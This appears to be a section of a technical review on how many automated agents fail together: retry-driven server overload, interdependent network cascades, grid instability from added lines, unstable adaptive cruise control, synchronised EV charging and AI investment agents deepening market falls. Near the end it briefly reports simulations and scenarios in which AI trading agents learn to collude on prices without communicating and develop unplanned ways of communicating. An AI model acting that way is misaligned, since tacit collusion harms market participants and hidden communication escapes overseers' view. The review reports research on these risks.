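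In the main example, a server that can handle 10 requests a second receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for an answer and retry up to three times. The server completes about 90 requests in nine seconds, so a request that joins a queue much longer than that will probably time out. In a simulation, the load rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, and the queue was still full 600 seconds after the load returned to normal.

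The model gives the average direction in which the system moves from each state. When the queue is short, it tends to empty. Beyond a tipping point, which the paper puts at between about 65 and 100 queued requests depending on the calculation, it tends to fill. The standard queueing model without retries has no such tipping point, which may be one reason queueing theorists gave little attention to metastability.

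The chain always recovers eventually, because a long enough run of luck will drain the queue. Alvaro and colleagues therefore call a system metastable if it quickly enters one of two or more groups of states but takes far longer to move between them. Farahbakhsh and colleagues instead require a failure that recurs forever. The difference hardly matters to an operator if recovery by chance would take weeks.

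With the other settings fixed, the model predicts metastability for arrival rates between 9 and 10.5 requests a second and for timeouts between 5 and 10 seconds. It also predicts that cutting arrivals to 8 a second after a surge lets the system recover quickly, and a simulation confirmed this. For two linked servers, the calculated time to settle was 10 million seconds, or about 116 days, even though the map of average movements looked stable.

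Spare capacity does not always let a system recover from overload. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5. Clients waited five seconds for a reply and retried up to five times. When traffic rose to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, a server whose queue could hold 150 requests stayed overloaded after the surge, while one with a limit of 35 recovered. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, three times the timeout, so clients retried before they got a reply. A queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds. The longer queue made the failure persist, although it seems like a sensible precaution because the server turns fewer requests away.

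The evidence for the model's accuracy is encouraging but limited. Its first predictions differed noticeably from the simulator's results, so the researchers adjusted its arrival rate and timeout to fit simulated data. The adjusted model matched the simulator closely, but this comparison used the same two starting points as the fitting, an empty queue and a full one. Isaacs and colleagues also reproduced a failure in an emulator running on real cloud infrastructure. The share of requests that were retries was 20% higher there than in the simulator, and the researchers had not yet found out why.

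They add that the Markov model becomes less precise as retries multiply, which is when an operator would need it most. It is therefore better at finding dangerous settings than at predicting how long an outage will last. The model is still useful because it can analyse in seconds a configuration that would take hours or more to test on a real service.

### Two networks that depend on each other

A power grid needs a communications network to control it, and that network needs power. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, studied such pairs of networks with a simple model. Each network has the same number of nodes, with links placed at random. Every node depends on one partner in the other network, and both fail if either does. A node also fails if it loses its connection to the largest cluster in its own network.

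Removing some nodes from one network disables their partners in a second network, which cuts other nodes off from that network's main cluster. Those failures disable more nodes in the first network, and so on. The result is a *cascade*, a sequence of failures in which each one makes the next more likely.

Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, k the average number of links per node, and P the share still working at the end. For very large networks, the equations are

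one network: P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))

two interdependent networks: P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))²

The bracket is the chance that a node has a link to the working cluster. It is squared for two networks because a node and its partner each need such a link. When P is small, the bracket is roughly kP, so the working cluster in a single network can shrink smoothly to nothing as damage increases. With two networks, the right side is proportional to P², which is far smaller than P, so the working cluster can't persist at a small size and must be either large or gone.

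With an average of four links per node, the equations give these results:

| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, one network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 96% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

At 20% damage, the two systems look similar. At 38%, more than a third of the interdependent system still works, but one more percentage point of damage destroys it. An operator who had tested each network alone would expect the system to survive nearly twice that much damage.

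A single network with a few highly connected hubs resists random damage well, because most failures miss the hubs. Interdependence reverses this advantage, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail with it. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, among interdependent networks with the same average number of links, those with hubs collapsed after less damage than more uniform ones.

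The model's main weakness is that failures spread only along connections and dependencies, whereas in a real grid the load of a failed power line can shift to lines far away. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014) compared a simple model of this kind with three more realistic models of power systems. In the simple model, having no coupling between power and communications was best, but the more realistic models led to the opposite conclusion. This is plausible because communications also help operators relieve overloaded lines.

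In *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014) agree that the analysis must include power flows. They found that dependencies between the networks can still cause cascades, but that a control policy that redistributed power to avoid overloads and keep communications running preserved nearly the maximum possible supply in many scenarios. The abrupt collapse is therefore a good reason to study two networks together, but its thresholds shouldn't be applied to a real grid.

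### Designs tuned for expected disturbances

Carlson and Doyle argued in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that careful design can itself create fragility. They modelled a forest as a 32-by-32 grid of cells, each either planted or empty. A spark that lands on a tree burns it and every tree connected to it. The planner knows where sparks are most likely to land and wants as many trees as possible to remain after a spark.

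If trees are planted at random on a grid and fill more than about 59% of its cells, they tend to form one connected mass, and a single spark can burn most of it. Carlson and Doyle instead added trees one at a time, each where it would most increase the expected number of surviving trees, and more than 90% of the cells could still hold trees after an average fire. The resulting forest had many firebreaks where sparks were common and large unbroken stands where they were rare.

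A smaller example shows how a plan tuned to one pattern of sparks can do badly when the pattern changes. Suppose a strip of 1,000 trees has two equal halves, 99% of sparks land in the left half, and the planner can divide the strip into twelve blocks. The best plan puts eleven blocks on the left and leaves the right half as one block, for an average loss of 50 trees per fire. Six blocks on each side would lose 83. If sparks later become equally common on both sides, the tuned plan's average loss rises to 273 trees per fire, while the even plan's stays at 83.

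The tuned plan would clearly look better in records from the years before the change, just as the sites with a shared trigger looked better over the first fifty voltage dips. The tuned forest is also sensitive to small planting mistakes, since one tree in a firebreak can let a fire through. Similarly, the service with a cache in front of its database performs very well as long as the disturbances are the ones its designers expected.

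Carlson and Doyle say that their model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". In the model, a single planner optimises the whole forest, whereas a grid or a cloud service has many owners and agents that each optimise a part. The model therefore shows that good average performance can hide fragility, but not how separate agents would produce that fragility.

Critics have also questioned the statistical part of the theory, which says that optimised systems produce a *power law* of failure sizes, a pattern in which very large failures are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. *Re-inventing Willis* points out that a later version of the model obtains this power law only by assuming other power laws. This weakens the theory as an explanation of why blackouts vary so much in size, but it does not affect the argument about fragility. Carlson and Doyle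 themselves considered the power law the least important of the features they described.

### A new line that destabilises a grid

In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make traffic worse for everyone. This effect, called *Braess's paradox*, also appears in models of power grids, where a new line can prevent the generators from staying synchronised.

These models treat generators and consumers as rotating machines. The power on a line is its capacity multiplied by the sine of the angle between the machines at its ends, so a line carries half its capacity at 30 degrees and all of it at 90. In a steady state, the angles along every route between two machines must add up to the same total.

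Suppose a town uses 150 MW and every line can carry 100 MW. A nearby generator supplies 90 MW over one line, and a distant generator supplies 60 MW over a chain of four lines, so no line is overloaded. The nearby generator is 64 degrees ahead of the town in phase, and the distant one is 147 degrees ahead, or about 37 degrees per line.

An engineer now joins the two generators with another 100 MW line. The distant generator is further ahead, so power flows from it to the nearby one and on to the town, over the line that already carries 90 MW. That line reaches its limit when the new line carries only 10 MW. The distant generator is then 120 degrees ahead of the town along the chain but only about 96 degrees ahead along the new route. To make the angles equal, more power would have to take the new route, but the line from the nearby generator to the town can carry no more. The grid no longer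 has a stable steady state, even though every line was within its limit before the new one was added.

According to *Nonlocal failures in complex supply networks by single link additions* (2013), generators that fell out of step in a real grid would shut down automatically, which could cause a major outage. The paper also reports that model grids typically show the Braess paradox for at least some of the lines a planner could add. In *Linear Stability and the Braess Paradox in Coupled Oscillators Networks*, Coletta and Jacquod (2015) found that a new line can make the grid more or less stable whether it raises or lowers power flows, so checking that it relieves the other lines is not a sufficient test.

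The strongest reason to doubt that the paradox threatens real grids is that these simple models leave out some of the control real grids have. *Curing Braess' Paradox by Secondary Control in Power Grids* (2018) added secondary control, which adjusts the machines' power after a disturbance, to an eight-node grid that had lost stability when it gained a line. With this control at every node, the grid stayed stable because the controllers changed how much power each node supplied or used. The result depends on having control at every node and comes from one small network.

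Planners can also look for harmful lines before building them. *Predicting the occurrence of Braess paradox in the synchronization threshold* (2026) gives a method for predicting whether a proposed line would raise the minimum coupling strength that a network needs to stay synchronized. The method avoids recalculating the whole steady state for each proposed line, so a planner could screen many lines and simulate in detail only those it flags.

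## Road experiments with automated vehicles

A line of cars can be unstable even when each car is stable on its own, but the equations don't show whether this happens with the cars on sale. Manufacturers keep their control software private, so researchers have to infer it from how the cars drive.

### Seven cars and a 6 mph slowdown

Gunter and colleagues drove seven 2018 models from two manufacturers for more than 1,200 miles. In most runs, one test car followed one lead car, whose driver changed speed on a fixed schedule. On one schedule, the lead car alternated between 55 and 49 mph, holding each speed for at least 30 seconds. On another, it slowed by 6 to 20 mph for five seconds at a time. Satellite receivers recorded both cars' positions and speeds.

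Two cars are enough to estimate string stability if every car in the line would behave alike. Directly observing gap errors grow takes at least three cars, as Gunter and colleagues noted in an earlier test of a 2015 luxury electric car. In both studies, they therefore fitted a model instead. For the 2018 cars, they took the cruise-control equation, added a sensor delay, and searched for the gains, time gap, standstill gap and delay that best reproduced the test car's recorded speed. They fitted each model to part of one run and checked it against the other runs. Speed errors stayed below 0.8 metres per second, but the modelled gap for a hybrid car was off by 9.5 metres when the lead car slowed briefly.

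All seven models were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest following distance a driver could select. In a line without delays, stability requires k₁T² + 2k₂T to be at least 2. The fitted values give only 0.3 to 0.9, and the delays make the condition harder to meet.

In a road test, researchers drove seven identical cars behind an automated lead car at 50 mph, with cruise control on its shortest following setting. When the lead car slowed to 44 mph, each follower braked harder than the one ahead. The last car fell below 25 mph, the minimum speed for its cruise control, which handed control back to the driver.

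The drop in speed grew by an average of about 23% per car. If the growth was even, the first follower slowed by about 7 mph behind a car that had slowed by 6, and the fourth slowed by about 14 behind a car that had slowed by 11. Each of these drivers would have seen the car ahead brake and felt their own brake slightly harder, which would have given them little reason to complain to the manufacturer. The last driver would certainly have noticed the slowdown, but would probably have blamed the traffic. Six of the seven systems stayed engaged throughout.

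The fitted model had predicted that the last car would slow only to about 33 mph, so the two-car tests understated the problem. But the run used only one car model, and car models differed widely. In simulations of the same slowdown, the worst failed in lines of more than four cars, because the speed fell below the operating minimum or a gap closed completely. The hybrid worked in lines of up to 15. A string-unstable line can still damp some disturbances, as the 2015 electric car would have done in lines of moderate length.

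### Whether the finding still holds

Korbmacher and colleagues reviewed the later tests in 2025 and concluded that commercial systems are still not string stable. Tests of five cars in Sweden found response times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds and clear signs of instability, and ten cars on a Hungarian track gave the same result. Another team drove seven cars in a line for almost 500 kilometres on public roads. Other drivers kept cutting in, and lines of more than three or four cars became unstable enough to risk collisions. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the instability to manufacturers' preference for smooth, comfortable driving, which makes the systems slow to respond.

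The main disagreement concerns long following distances. In an analysis of OpenACC, a public collection of European tests, longer time gaps promoted stability, but Gunter and colleagues found every car unstable even at its longest gap setting. The claim that commercial cruise control is unstable is therefore safest when limited to short gaps.

It is also unclear whether these systems are worse than human drivers, who create traffic waves too. Korbmacher and colleagues say the systems are often worse, but the study they cite found reaction times comparable to those of humans and predicted the effect on traffic without measuring it. Gunter and colleagues left the question open.

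Evidence on newer cars is limited, as the latest tests of unmodified commercial systems in the review date from 2021. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026), a paper on predicting how lines of vehicles move, repeats that production systems are not necessarily string stable, but relies on earlier experiments. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (Geffen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results for electric cars under adaptive cruise control, which drove more smoothly than combustion cars and had over 85% fewer critical safety events. However, the data came from OpenACC, so the cars were not new, and the analysis split each line into pairs of cars. Pairs show only local behaviour, and the 2015 car that proved string unstable was also electric.

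The finding therefore stands for the cars that researchers have tested, but nobody should assume that it covers every car sold in 2026.

### One automated car among human drivers

An automated car can smooth the traffic around it. In one experiment, 22 cars started evenly spaced on a circular track 260 metres long. The drivers were told to close the gap ahead while driving safely, and did not know the purpose of the experiment. Stop-and-go waves soon appeared without any obstacle. When one car switched to automated control, it removed the waves made by the other 21 drivers.

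According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the traffic wave had settled into a regular pattern after about 90 seconds, and it came back when the automated car returned to human driving. This is strong evidence that the car's automated driving had suppressed the wave, because the track and the other drivers stayed the same. But the small single-lane circle was very artificial, since no one could change lanes and the automated car encountered its own effect on traffic again after one lap.

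### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, a group of universities and companies tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, a four-lane commuter route with daily stop-and-go traffic. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* describes the design. A central program, the Speed Planner, combined live traffic data with reports from the 100 test cars and sent each car a target speed over the mobile network. A controller in each car then used the car's existing sensors and overrode the standard cruise control. The team used several kinds of controller, including some trained by reinforcement learning.

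Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, measured the effect of one of these cars, a Toyota RAV4 with a hand-designed controller. The controller calculated three accelerations and always used the lowest. The first kept the RAV4 slow enough to stop safely if the car ahead braked as hard as it could. The second moved it towards a target speed, and the third anticipated the movements of the car ahead so that the RAV4 could react early and gently. Without central data, the target was roughly the average speed of the car ahead over one full wave, so the RAV4 could drive steadily while that car stopped and started.

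Roadside cameras tracked all the vehicles nearby. As the controlled car passed through one traffic wave, the variance of speeds in its lane was 19.6 m²/s² among vehicles up to 1,400 metres ahead and 52% lower, at 9.4 m²/s², among those up to 400 metres behind. In a lane with no controlled car, the wave continued through the whole stretch.

The smoothing effect extended only about 600 metres behind the car before oscillations returned. Measured across 1,400 metres in each direction, the variance was 5% higher behind the car than in front of it. If vehicles are 20 metres apart, about 30 fit in 600 metres, so keeping a whole lane smooth might take one controlled car in 30.

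These figures come from a single car and a single wave. Waves change as they travel, so part of the difference between front and back could have other causes, although the comparison with the other lane makes this less likely. The front sensor also lost the leader several times. Hayat and colleagues point out that if the controller kept treating the leader as slow, the car would also drive slowly, and the gap could grow too large for the radar to detect the leader again. They prevented this by making the controller gradually increase its estimate of the gap whenever the signal was missing.

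The effect of the whole fleet is harder to determine. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, report that the learned controllers smoothed traffic. The project's often-quoted energy saving of at least 10% was a target, according to CPS-VO's *Congestion Impacts Reduction via CAV-in-the-loop Lagrangian Energy Smoothing (CIRCLES)*, and lower speed variance behind one car does not show that the fleet met it.

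Simulations suggest larger savings are possible. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller on recorded journeys from the same road. When 4% of the vehicles used it, fuel savings exceeded 15% on journeys with many waves. The training score counted the fuel used by the automated car and the 24 human-driven ones behind it, so the controller was rewarded for helping traffic it could not detect. However, the automated cars left larger gaps and reduced throughput. Lane changes filled some of those gaps but weakened the smoothing.

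The RAV4 used the same kind of measurements as an ordinary cruise control, so local sensing does not by itself make traffic unstable. The designers gave the RAV4's controller a different goal.

### Cars that exchange messages

Another remedy is for cars to send one another radio messages about what they are doing. With radar alone, a car can react only after the gap or the leader's speed has changed. A radio message can report that the leader is starting to brake, so the follower can brake at almost the same moment.

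The most direct evidence in the review by Korbmacher and colleagues is a 2014 test of four cars that could drive with or without communication. The line was unstable with ordinary adaptive cruise control and stable when the cars exchanged messages. Communication also allows shorter gaps, and an earlier test reduced the time gap from the usual 1.1–2.2 seconds to 0.6 seconds. Much of the benefit remains if each car receives messages only from the one directly ahead. *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) describes a line in which each car receives messages from two of the cars ahead. This design met the condition for string stability in simulation before the team tried it on real vehicles.

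Late messages reduce this advantage. At a steady 30 metres per second, a follower that copies its leader's acceleration perfectly but 0.1 seconds late needs 3 metres more than its standstill gap to cover the delay. Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles*, review several formulas for the shortest stable time gap. One adds the message delay to the lag of the engine and brakes, provided the lag is longer than the delay. A car with a lag of 0.3 seconds and a message delay of 0.1 seconds would need a gap of at least 0.4 seconds. Some methods that compensate for delay require all the cars to have synchronised clocks.

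Lost messages are harder to handle, because a car that receives none has to rely on its own sensors and keep a longer gap. At 30 metres per second, increasing the gap from 0.6 to 1.1 seconds means dropping back 15 metres, which one car can do without much trouble. If a radio channel became overloaded and a line of 20 cars lost contact together, they would all respond in the same way, like the hundred sites. The line would have to stretch by 300 metres, and the last car would have to drive 5 metres per second slower than the first for a full minute.

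Massow and colleagues reduce the radio traffic by having each car receive messages only from the car directly ahead. Messages from a distant leader are more likely to get lost, and combining data from several cars adds errors. Their retrofitted production cars pulled away from a standstill with gaps of less than 3 metres. Fixed gaps like these let disturbances grow along the line, as the theory predicts, but the researchers accepted this to get more cars through a green light. They limit the length of the line with a very simple system measure, a count passed from car to car. Each car adds one to the count, and when it passes a set maximum, that car switches to a time gap and starts a new group.

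### What a short test can miss

Road tests are good at establishing cause because researchers control the conditions, whereas motorway cameras only record the waves that occur. On a test track, researchers choose the disturbance, so they know that a 6 mph slowdown led to the last car's braking. On the ring road, they could switch the automated car's control on and off.

Tests on short lines of cars cannot establish much about long ones. If each car amplified a disturbance by only 1%, a 6 mph slowdown would grow to 6.4 mph over seven cars, which would be easy to miss. Over 200 cars, it would grow to about 44 mph. A fitted model can extend the results to longer lines, but in the eight-car test the model's predictions were already too optimistic after seven followers.

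Road experiments provide even weaker evidence about rare events. If a failure never occurred in 1,200 miles of driving, the test would show with 95% confidence only that the failure happens less than about once every 400 miles. A sensor fault that occurs once in a million miles would almost certainly not appear in the test, although a large fleet would encounter it every day.

Real traffic also mixes many makes of car with human drivers, so a line of identical cars may represent it poorly. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, 2026) cites earlier work in which treating all vehicles as identical overestimated the instability. The study fitted a standard car-following model to a large set of recorded trajectories of automated and human-driven cars, then simulated different mixtures. In most conditions, automated cars were more likely than human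 drivers to amplify slow disturbances, and the amplification was stronger when automated cars drove in clusters. The share of automated cars on a road is therefore not enough to predict whether traffic will be stable. While automated cars are few, they will mostly drive among humans, and the effect of long clusters may not appear until many more people own automated cars.

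## Simulations and scenario studies of automated agents in grids and markets

Researchers who study very large groups of agents mostly rely on simulation, because nobody can put ten million electric cars on a real grid as an experiment. A simulation can include machines that nobody has bought yet and can repeat the same day with one rule changed. But its results depend on its assumptions, and the most important one is usually how the system responds when many agents do the same thing.

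### Thermostats that switch together

A heat pump's thermostat switches the pump on when the room reaches a lower temperature limit and off when it reaches an upper one. Suppose 10,000 identical pumps each draw 3 kilowatts (kW) when on and keep their rooms between 20 and 21°C. Each room takes 10 minutes to warm by a degree with the pump on and 20 minutes to cool by a degree with it off. The pumps are all at different points in their cycles, so a third of them are on at any moment and the total load is a steady 10 MW.

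A grid operator who is short of power now tells every thermostat to lower both limits by one degree. All the pumps switch off at once. After 20 minutes the coolest rooms reach 19°C and their pumps restart, and from then on the load swings between zero and 15 MW every half-hour. Once the rooms have cooled, each one stays within its new limits and its pump still runs a third of the time. A household would notice nothing wrong, but the grid now has to follow these swings in load.

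Operators can steer total demand through small changes to thermostat settings that have little effect on comfort, but sudden simultaneous changes make the units cycle in step. In *Efficient Desynchronization of Thermostatically Controlled Loads*, Bendtsen and Sridharan (2013) proposed a rule that each unit follows on its own, without central control or messages between units. They proved that identical units following it drift back out of step, and their simulations suggest that it also works for mixed units. In real homes, differences between buildings would eventually spread the cycles out, but they would not prevent the initial drop in load.

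### Electric cars and the cheapest hour

Electric cars are a bigger concern because each one can draw more power than the rest of the house. If every owner pays a price that changes hourly and has a charger that runs during the cheapest hours, all the cars on a street may charge at the same time. Each owner gets the lowest possible bill, but the local transformer carries a load it was not built for.

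*Smart charging without rebound peaks* (Hirth, 2026) simulated 100 German households that share a transformer over one year. In the main comparison, 50 of them own a price-optimised electric car with a 60 kWh battery and an 11 kW charger. The cars have different driving patterns, must be at least 80% charged at each departure, and can sell power back to the grid. Each household minimises its annual bill with perfect knowledge of future prices.

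Hirth ran the model in two ways. In one, the cars faced the German wholesale prices of 2025, which their charging did not affect. In the other, the price rose with the cube of residual demand, which is total demand, including charging, minus wind and solar output. This version assumed 190,000 identical neighbourhoods, with 9.5 million cars in total.

The study measured stress as the average load in the busiest 1% of hours, adjusted for the 18% more electricity that the households used. This load rose by 260% with fixed prices and by 5% with responsive prices. Without the adjustment, the transformer's peak would rise from 143 kW to roughly 600 kW with fixed prices and to 177 kW with responsive prices. Fifty cars charging at full power draw 550 kW, so with fixed prices nearly the whole street charges at once.

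Responsive prices help because charging raises prices in the cheap hours. The cars then spread out over more hours until no owner could save money by charging at a different time. The smaller price differences also make it less profitable to buy power and sell it back, so individual driving habits and solar panels have more influence on when each car charges.

Hirth reviewed 38 simulations of price-responsive charging, 34 of which assumed that charging did not affect prices. One of those, by Lilienkamp and Namockel, gave half the households electric cars and found no transformer overloads under a flat tariff but about 4,800 a year under time-varying ones. The four simulations in which charging did affect prices found smaller peaks, but in one of them charging still added as much as 40 gigawatts (GW) to national demand in single hours.

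The 5% figure is unreliable because the responsive prices are national, while transformers are local. If only a quarter of neighbourhoods have this many cars, the national price reacts less strongly to their charging, and the local peak rises by about three-quarters instead of 5%. Hirth's assumption that all neighbourhoods are alike therefore understates the rise in the local peak.

The model also assumes that electricity retailers correctly anticipate what all the cars will do. Hirth notes that anecdotal evidence suggests they do not. Of the six field studies in the review, five found a new peak, even though few households had electric cars. Four of those five peaks arose under time-of-use tariffs, whose cheap hours are set in advance and cannot change when many cars charge at once. The 5% is best read as what a well-functioning market could achieve.

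If electric cars fail to anticipate one another's charging, they may all pay more. Suppose a fleet needs 10 GW for one hour and can charge in either of two night hours. The price in each hour is €50 per megawatt-hour plus €3 for every gigawatt of charging. If the cars split evenly, they all pay €65 per megawatt-hour. If every car instead picks the hour that was cheaper the night before, the whole fleet switches hours every night, so the price in each hour alternates between €50 and €80 and the cars always pay €80.

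Price-responsive demand has made the price more volatile here, although each car follows a sensible rule. This can be fixed while still letting the cars respond to the price. If a random tenth of them update their choice each night and the rest repeat their last one, the two prices settle to within €2 of each other after about a week.

The cars in Hirth's study calculate a perfect schedule, which real chargers can't do. *Smart charging of large fleets of Electric Vehicles* (Rate, Le Guern and colleagues, 2026) studies chargers that learn instead. Each car has its own agent, which receives only local information such as the price, the battery's charge and the time available. The simulations compare two learning methods and include mixed fleets, where some cars use one method and some use the other. Mixed fleets are a useful test because cars from competing manufacturers are unlikely to learn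 in the same way.

### Agents that manage investments

Prices discourage crowding in the charging market, but in a falling stock market they can encourage it, since selling lowers prices and lower prices can trigger more selling. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated AI agents that manage savings for many clients and asked when they would worsen a market fall.

Every simulated client has an agent that forms a view of 20 large American stocks, chooses a portfolio, runs an automatic risk check and trades. Half the agents have a volatility target, a rule that cuts shareholdings when recent price swings exceed a limit. Three in ten have a drawdown rule, which halves a client's holdings once the client has lost 15% from the peak. Clients also consult their agents more often after large market moves. The simulation builds stock returns from reshuffled blocks of real returns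 from 1990 to 2022, then adjusts prices for the agents' combined trades. The adjustment grows with the square root of the imbalance between buying and selling, so four times as much net selling has twice the effect.

Kohli's main measure of extreme loss is the five-day fall caused by the agents that is exceeded in only 1% of five-day periods. This loss is 0.62% when agents manage 1% of the market, 1.41% when they manage 5%, and 2.16% when they manage 15%. These losses are about one and a half to nearly two times as large as those from an older kind of automated adviser, which uses the same views but reviews each client once a month on staggered dates. The ratio is uncertain because it comes from only three runs at each market share.

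Market volatility, which a supervisor would probably watch, rose only from 19.5% a year without the agents to 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market. Each client's risk rule works as intended, and even this standard market-wide measure masks the damage because it falls on a few days.

#### What shared models do

The agents' views depend on a few AI models. Kohli calculates how many independent investors the whole population resembles:

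effective number = 1 / [(1 − h) × (c + (1 − c) × H)]

Here h is the share of the variation in views that is personal to each client, c is the share of the rest that is common to all the models, and H is the sum of the squared market shares of the model providers. One provider had 80.5% of chatbot use in September 2026, which makes H about 0.66. With h at 0.4 and c at 0.48, the effective number is 2.0, however many clients there are. Splitting the market among a very large number of tiny providers would raise the effective number only to 3.5, because the variation common to all the models would remain.

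In the simulation, having so few independent views did not deepen a crash. An agent that favors one stock usually sells another to buy it, so shared views move money between stocks and cause crowding in some of them, but take little money out of the market as a whole. Market-wide losses came from the automatic rules, which make many agents cut their shareholdings at the same time.

Shared models matter far more when a provider makes a mistake. Kohli fed five days of false bad news to the agents of a single provider. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of the agents and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers.

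Most of the damage in Kohli's simulated economies came from agents reacting together to the same market swings, and much less came from cascades, in which agents' sales trigger further sales by others. If each 1% fall triggers enough selling to cause a further fall of κ%, an initial fall grows by a factor of 1/(1 − κ), which is 2 when κ is 0.5 and 5 when it is 0.8. In these economies κ stayed small because the effect of each extra sale shrinks as the imbalance grows.

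#### Which remedies worked

Kohli tested each remedy on the same simulated clients and market histories, with agents managing 5% of the market.

| Remedy | Change in the extreme loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | 0% (±5) |
| More personalised views | +6% (±3) |
| Heavy random noise in each agent's views | +12% (±4) |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Capping the agents' share of trading in a rush | −35% (±4) |
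| Varying the settings of the selling rules | −52% (±6) |
| The last three together | −63% (±4) |

The three remedies that change the agents' views did not help. The other three change when and how much the agents trade, and together they removed almost two-thirds of the extreme loss at no measurable cost to clients.

The better way to reduce the loss depends on the rule the agents use. When every agent used a volatility target, varying the settings cut the loss by 65% and slower trading cut it by 19%. When every agent used a drawdown rule, slower trading cut it by 34%, and varying the settings made no clear difference. Clients already reach a 15% loss at different times because they hold different portfolios.

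Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The danger is greatest in fast crashes. In 2020, when the 20 stocks fell by 39.7%, the agents would have deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 with the three remedies in place. In 2008, they would have raised the lowest point slightly, because they sold early and bought again before the market bottomed.

These results are less certain than the precise figures suggest. The simulated agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, although Kohli sets the similarity of their views from measurements of real language models. The simulation also leaves out professional traders, who might buy when the agents sell, or sell ahead of them. Nobody yet has data on how such agents trade at scale, so the share of the market they manage is an assumption. The comparison between remedies is probably more reliable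 than the size of any loss, because the combined remedy cut the extreme loss by 59% to 70% under all 14 alternative sets of assumptions.

### Measuring correlation without pooling client data

No investment platform can see what the clients of other platforms are doing, and none may share its own clients' trades. Kohli therefore proposes sharing only totals. Each platform divides every client's net trade by that client's usual trade size, limits extreme values and adds up the results. A cryptographic method then combines the platforms' totals, so the supervisor sees only the sum for the whole market, with random noise added to protect individuals.

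The sum is enough because trades cancel out less when they are correlated. The trades of a million independent clients would mostly cancel out, typically leaving a daily sum of about 1,000 in either direction. If the average correlation between clients were 0.3, the daily sum would typically be about 550,000. The effective number of independent traders is the square of the number of clients divided by the average squared sum, which is a million in the first case and 3.3 in the second.

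The noise needed to hide one person is tiny compared with a correlated sum. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting that Kohli tried, the typical error in the effective number was 0.2%. The noise matters more if the same total also triggers the cap on trading. In that case, false alarms added about 23 capped days in every 100 with 100,000 clients, but none with ten million.

However, an accurate measure of correlation predicted losses poorly, because very similar agents are harmless if they trade little. Kohli simulated 240 economies with random settings, measured each one during the first half of its run and tried to predict extreme losses in the second half. The correlation between clients' trades explained about 1% of the variation in those losses. An index that combined the size of the agents' total daily flow with market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained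 56%. The index had an advantage in this test, because Kohli derived its form from the same model that generated the economies.

The method should work for other agents that act every day, such as car chargers. It would be much less useful for the hundred sites with a shared voltage setting, because every total would be zero until the first disconnection.

### Are simulated agents too uniform?

These simulations may find synchronised behaviour partly because their agents are identical. In Kohli's model, varying the settings of the selling rules halved the extreme loss, so if real platforms' settings already vary that much, the baseline loss is about twice as high as it should be. Traffic models that treat all vehicles as identical have similarly overestimated how unstable traffic is.

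But diversity helps only if it makes agents respond differently to the shared signal. The cars in Hirth's study had different owners, journeys and departure times, but with fixed prices they still charged together because the same hours were cheap for all of them. In Kohli's model, using ten different AI providers did not change market-wide losses, because the selling rules all responded to the same market.

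Differences between agents can also disappear under stress, when they are most needed. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) simulated trading agents that several firms had trained separately on similar data. The correlation between the agents' positions was about the same in calm and stressed markets, but the risk of joint losses rose from 39.2% to 79.3% under stress because a strong common signal outweighed the small differences in what the agents had learned. Someone who checked only the correlation would have had little warning of this increase.

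Agents built on language models may also become more alike as they improve. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) gave 64 market scenarios to seven models and found that pairs of more capable models made more similar errors. Whether a pair came from the same provider made no significant difference to this similarity. The evidence is early, since seven models form only 21 overlapping pairs. Still, it suggests that buying from several suppliers may give less protection against shared errors than it appears to.

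Measurement is therefore needed to establish how uniform real agents are, and the settings that trigger their actions matter more than the brand of the model. A regulator could collect those settings from manufacturers and platforms and rerun the simulations with their actual distribution.

### Scenario studies and taxonomies

Scenarios and surveys show what people think is possible but do not measure how often it happens. They can still help researchers decide what to simulate or test, and they cover kinds of failure that nobody has yet modelled well.

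In their smart-grid scenario, Darius and colleagues describe four patterns that could arise among AI agents in a layered electricity system. Trading agents could follow one another and make prices volatile. They could also learn to keep prices high without agreeing to. Interactions between different kinds of agent could make the market chaotic, and agents could develop ways of communicating that nobody designed.

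Of these patterns, herding has the most support from the work above, since simulated cars, thermostats and investment agents all show some form of it. Unspoken price-fixing appears in other simulations, including ones that *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* cites, where trading agents learned to collude without communicating. Darius and colleagues based their scenarios on recent research on intelligent systems, not on incidents on grids, and they say the field is at its beginning.

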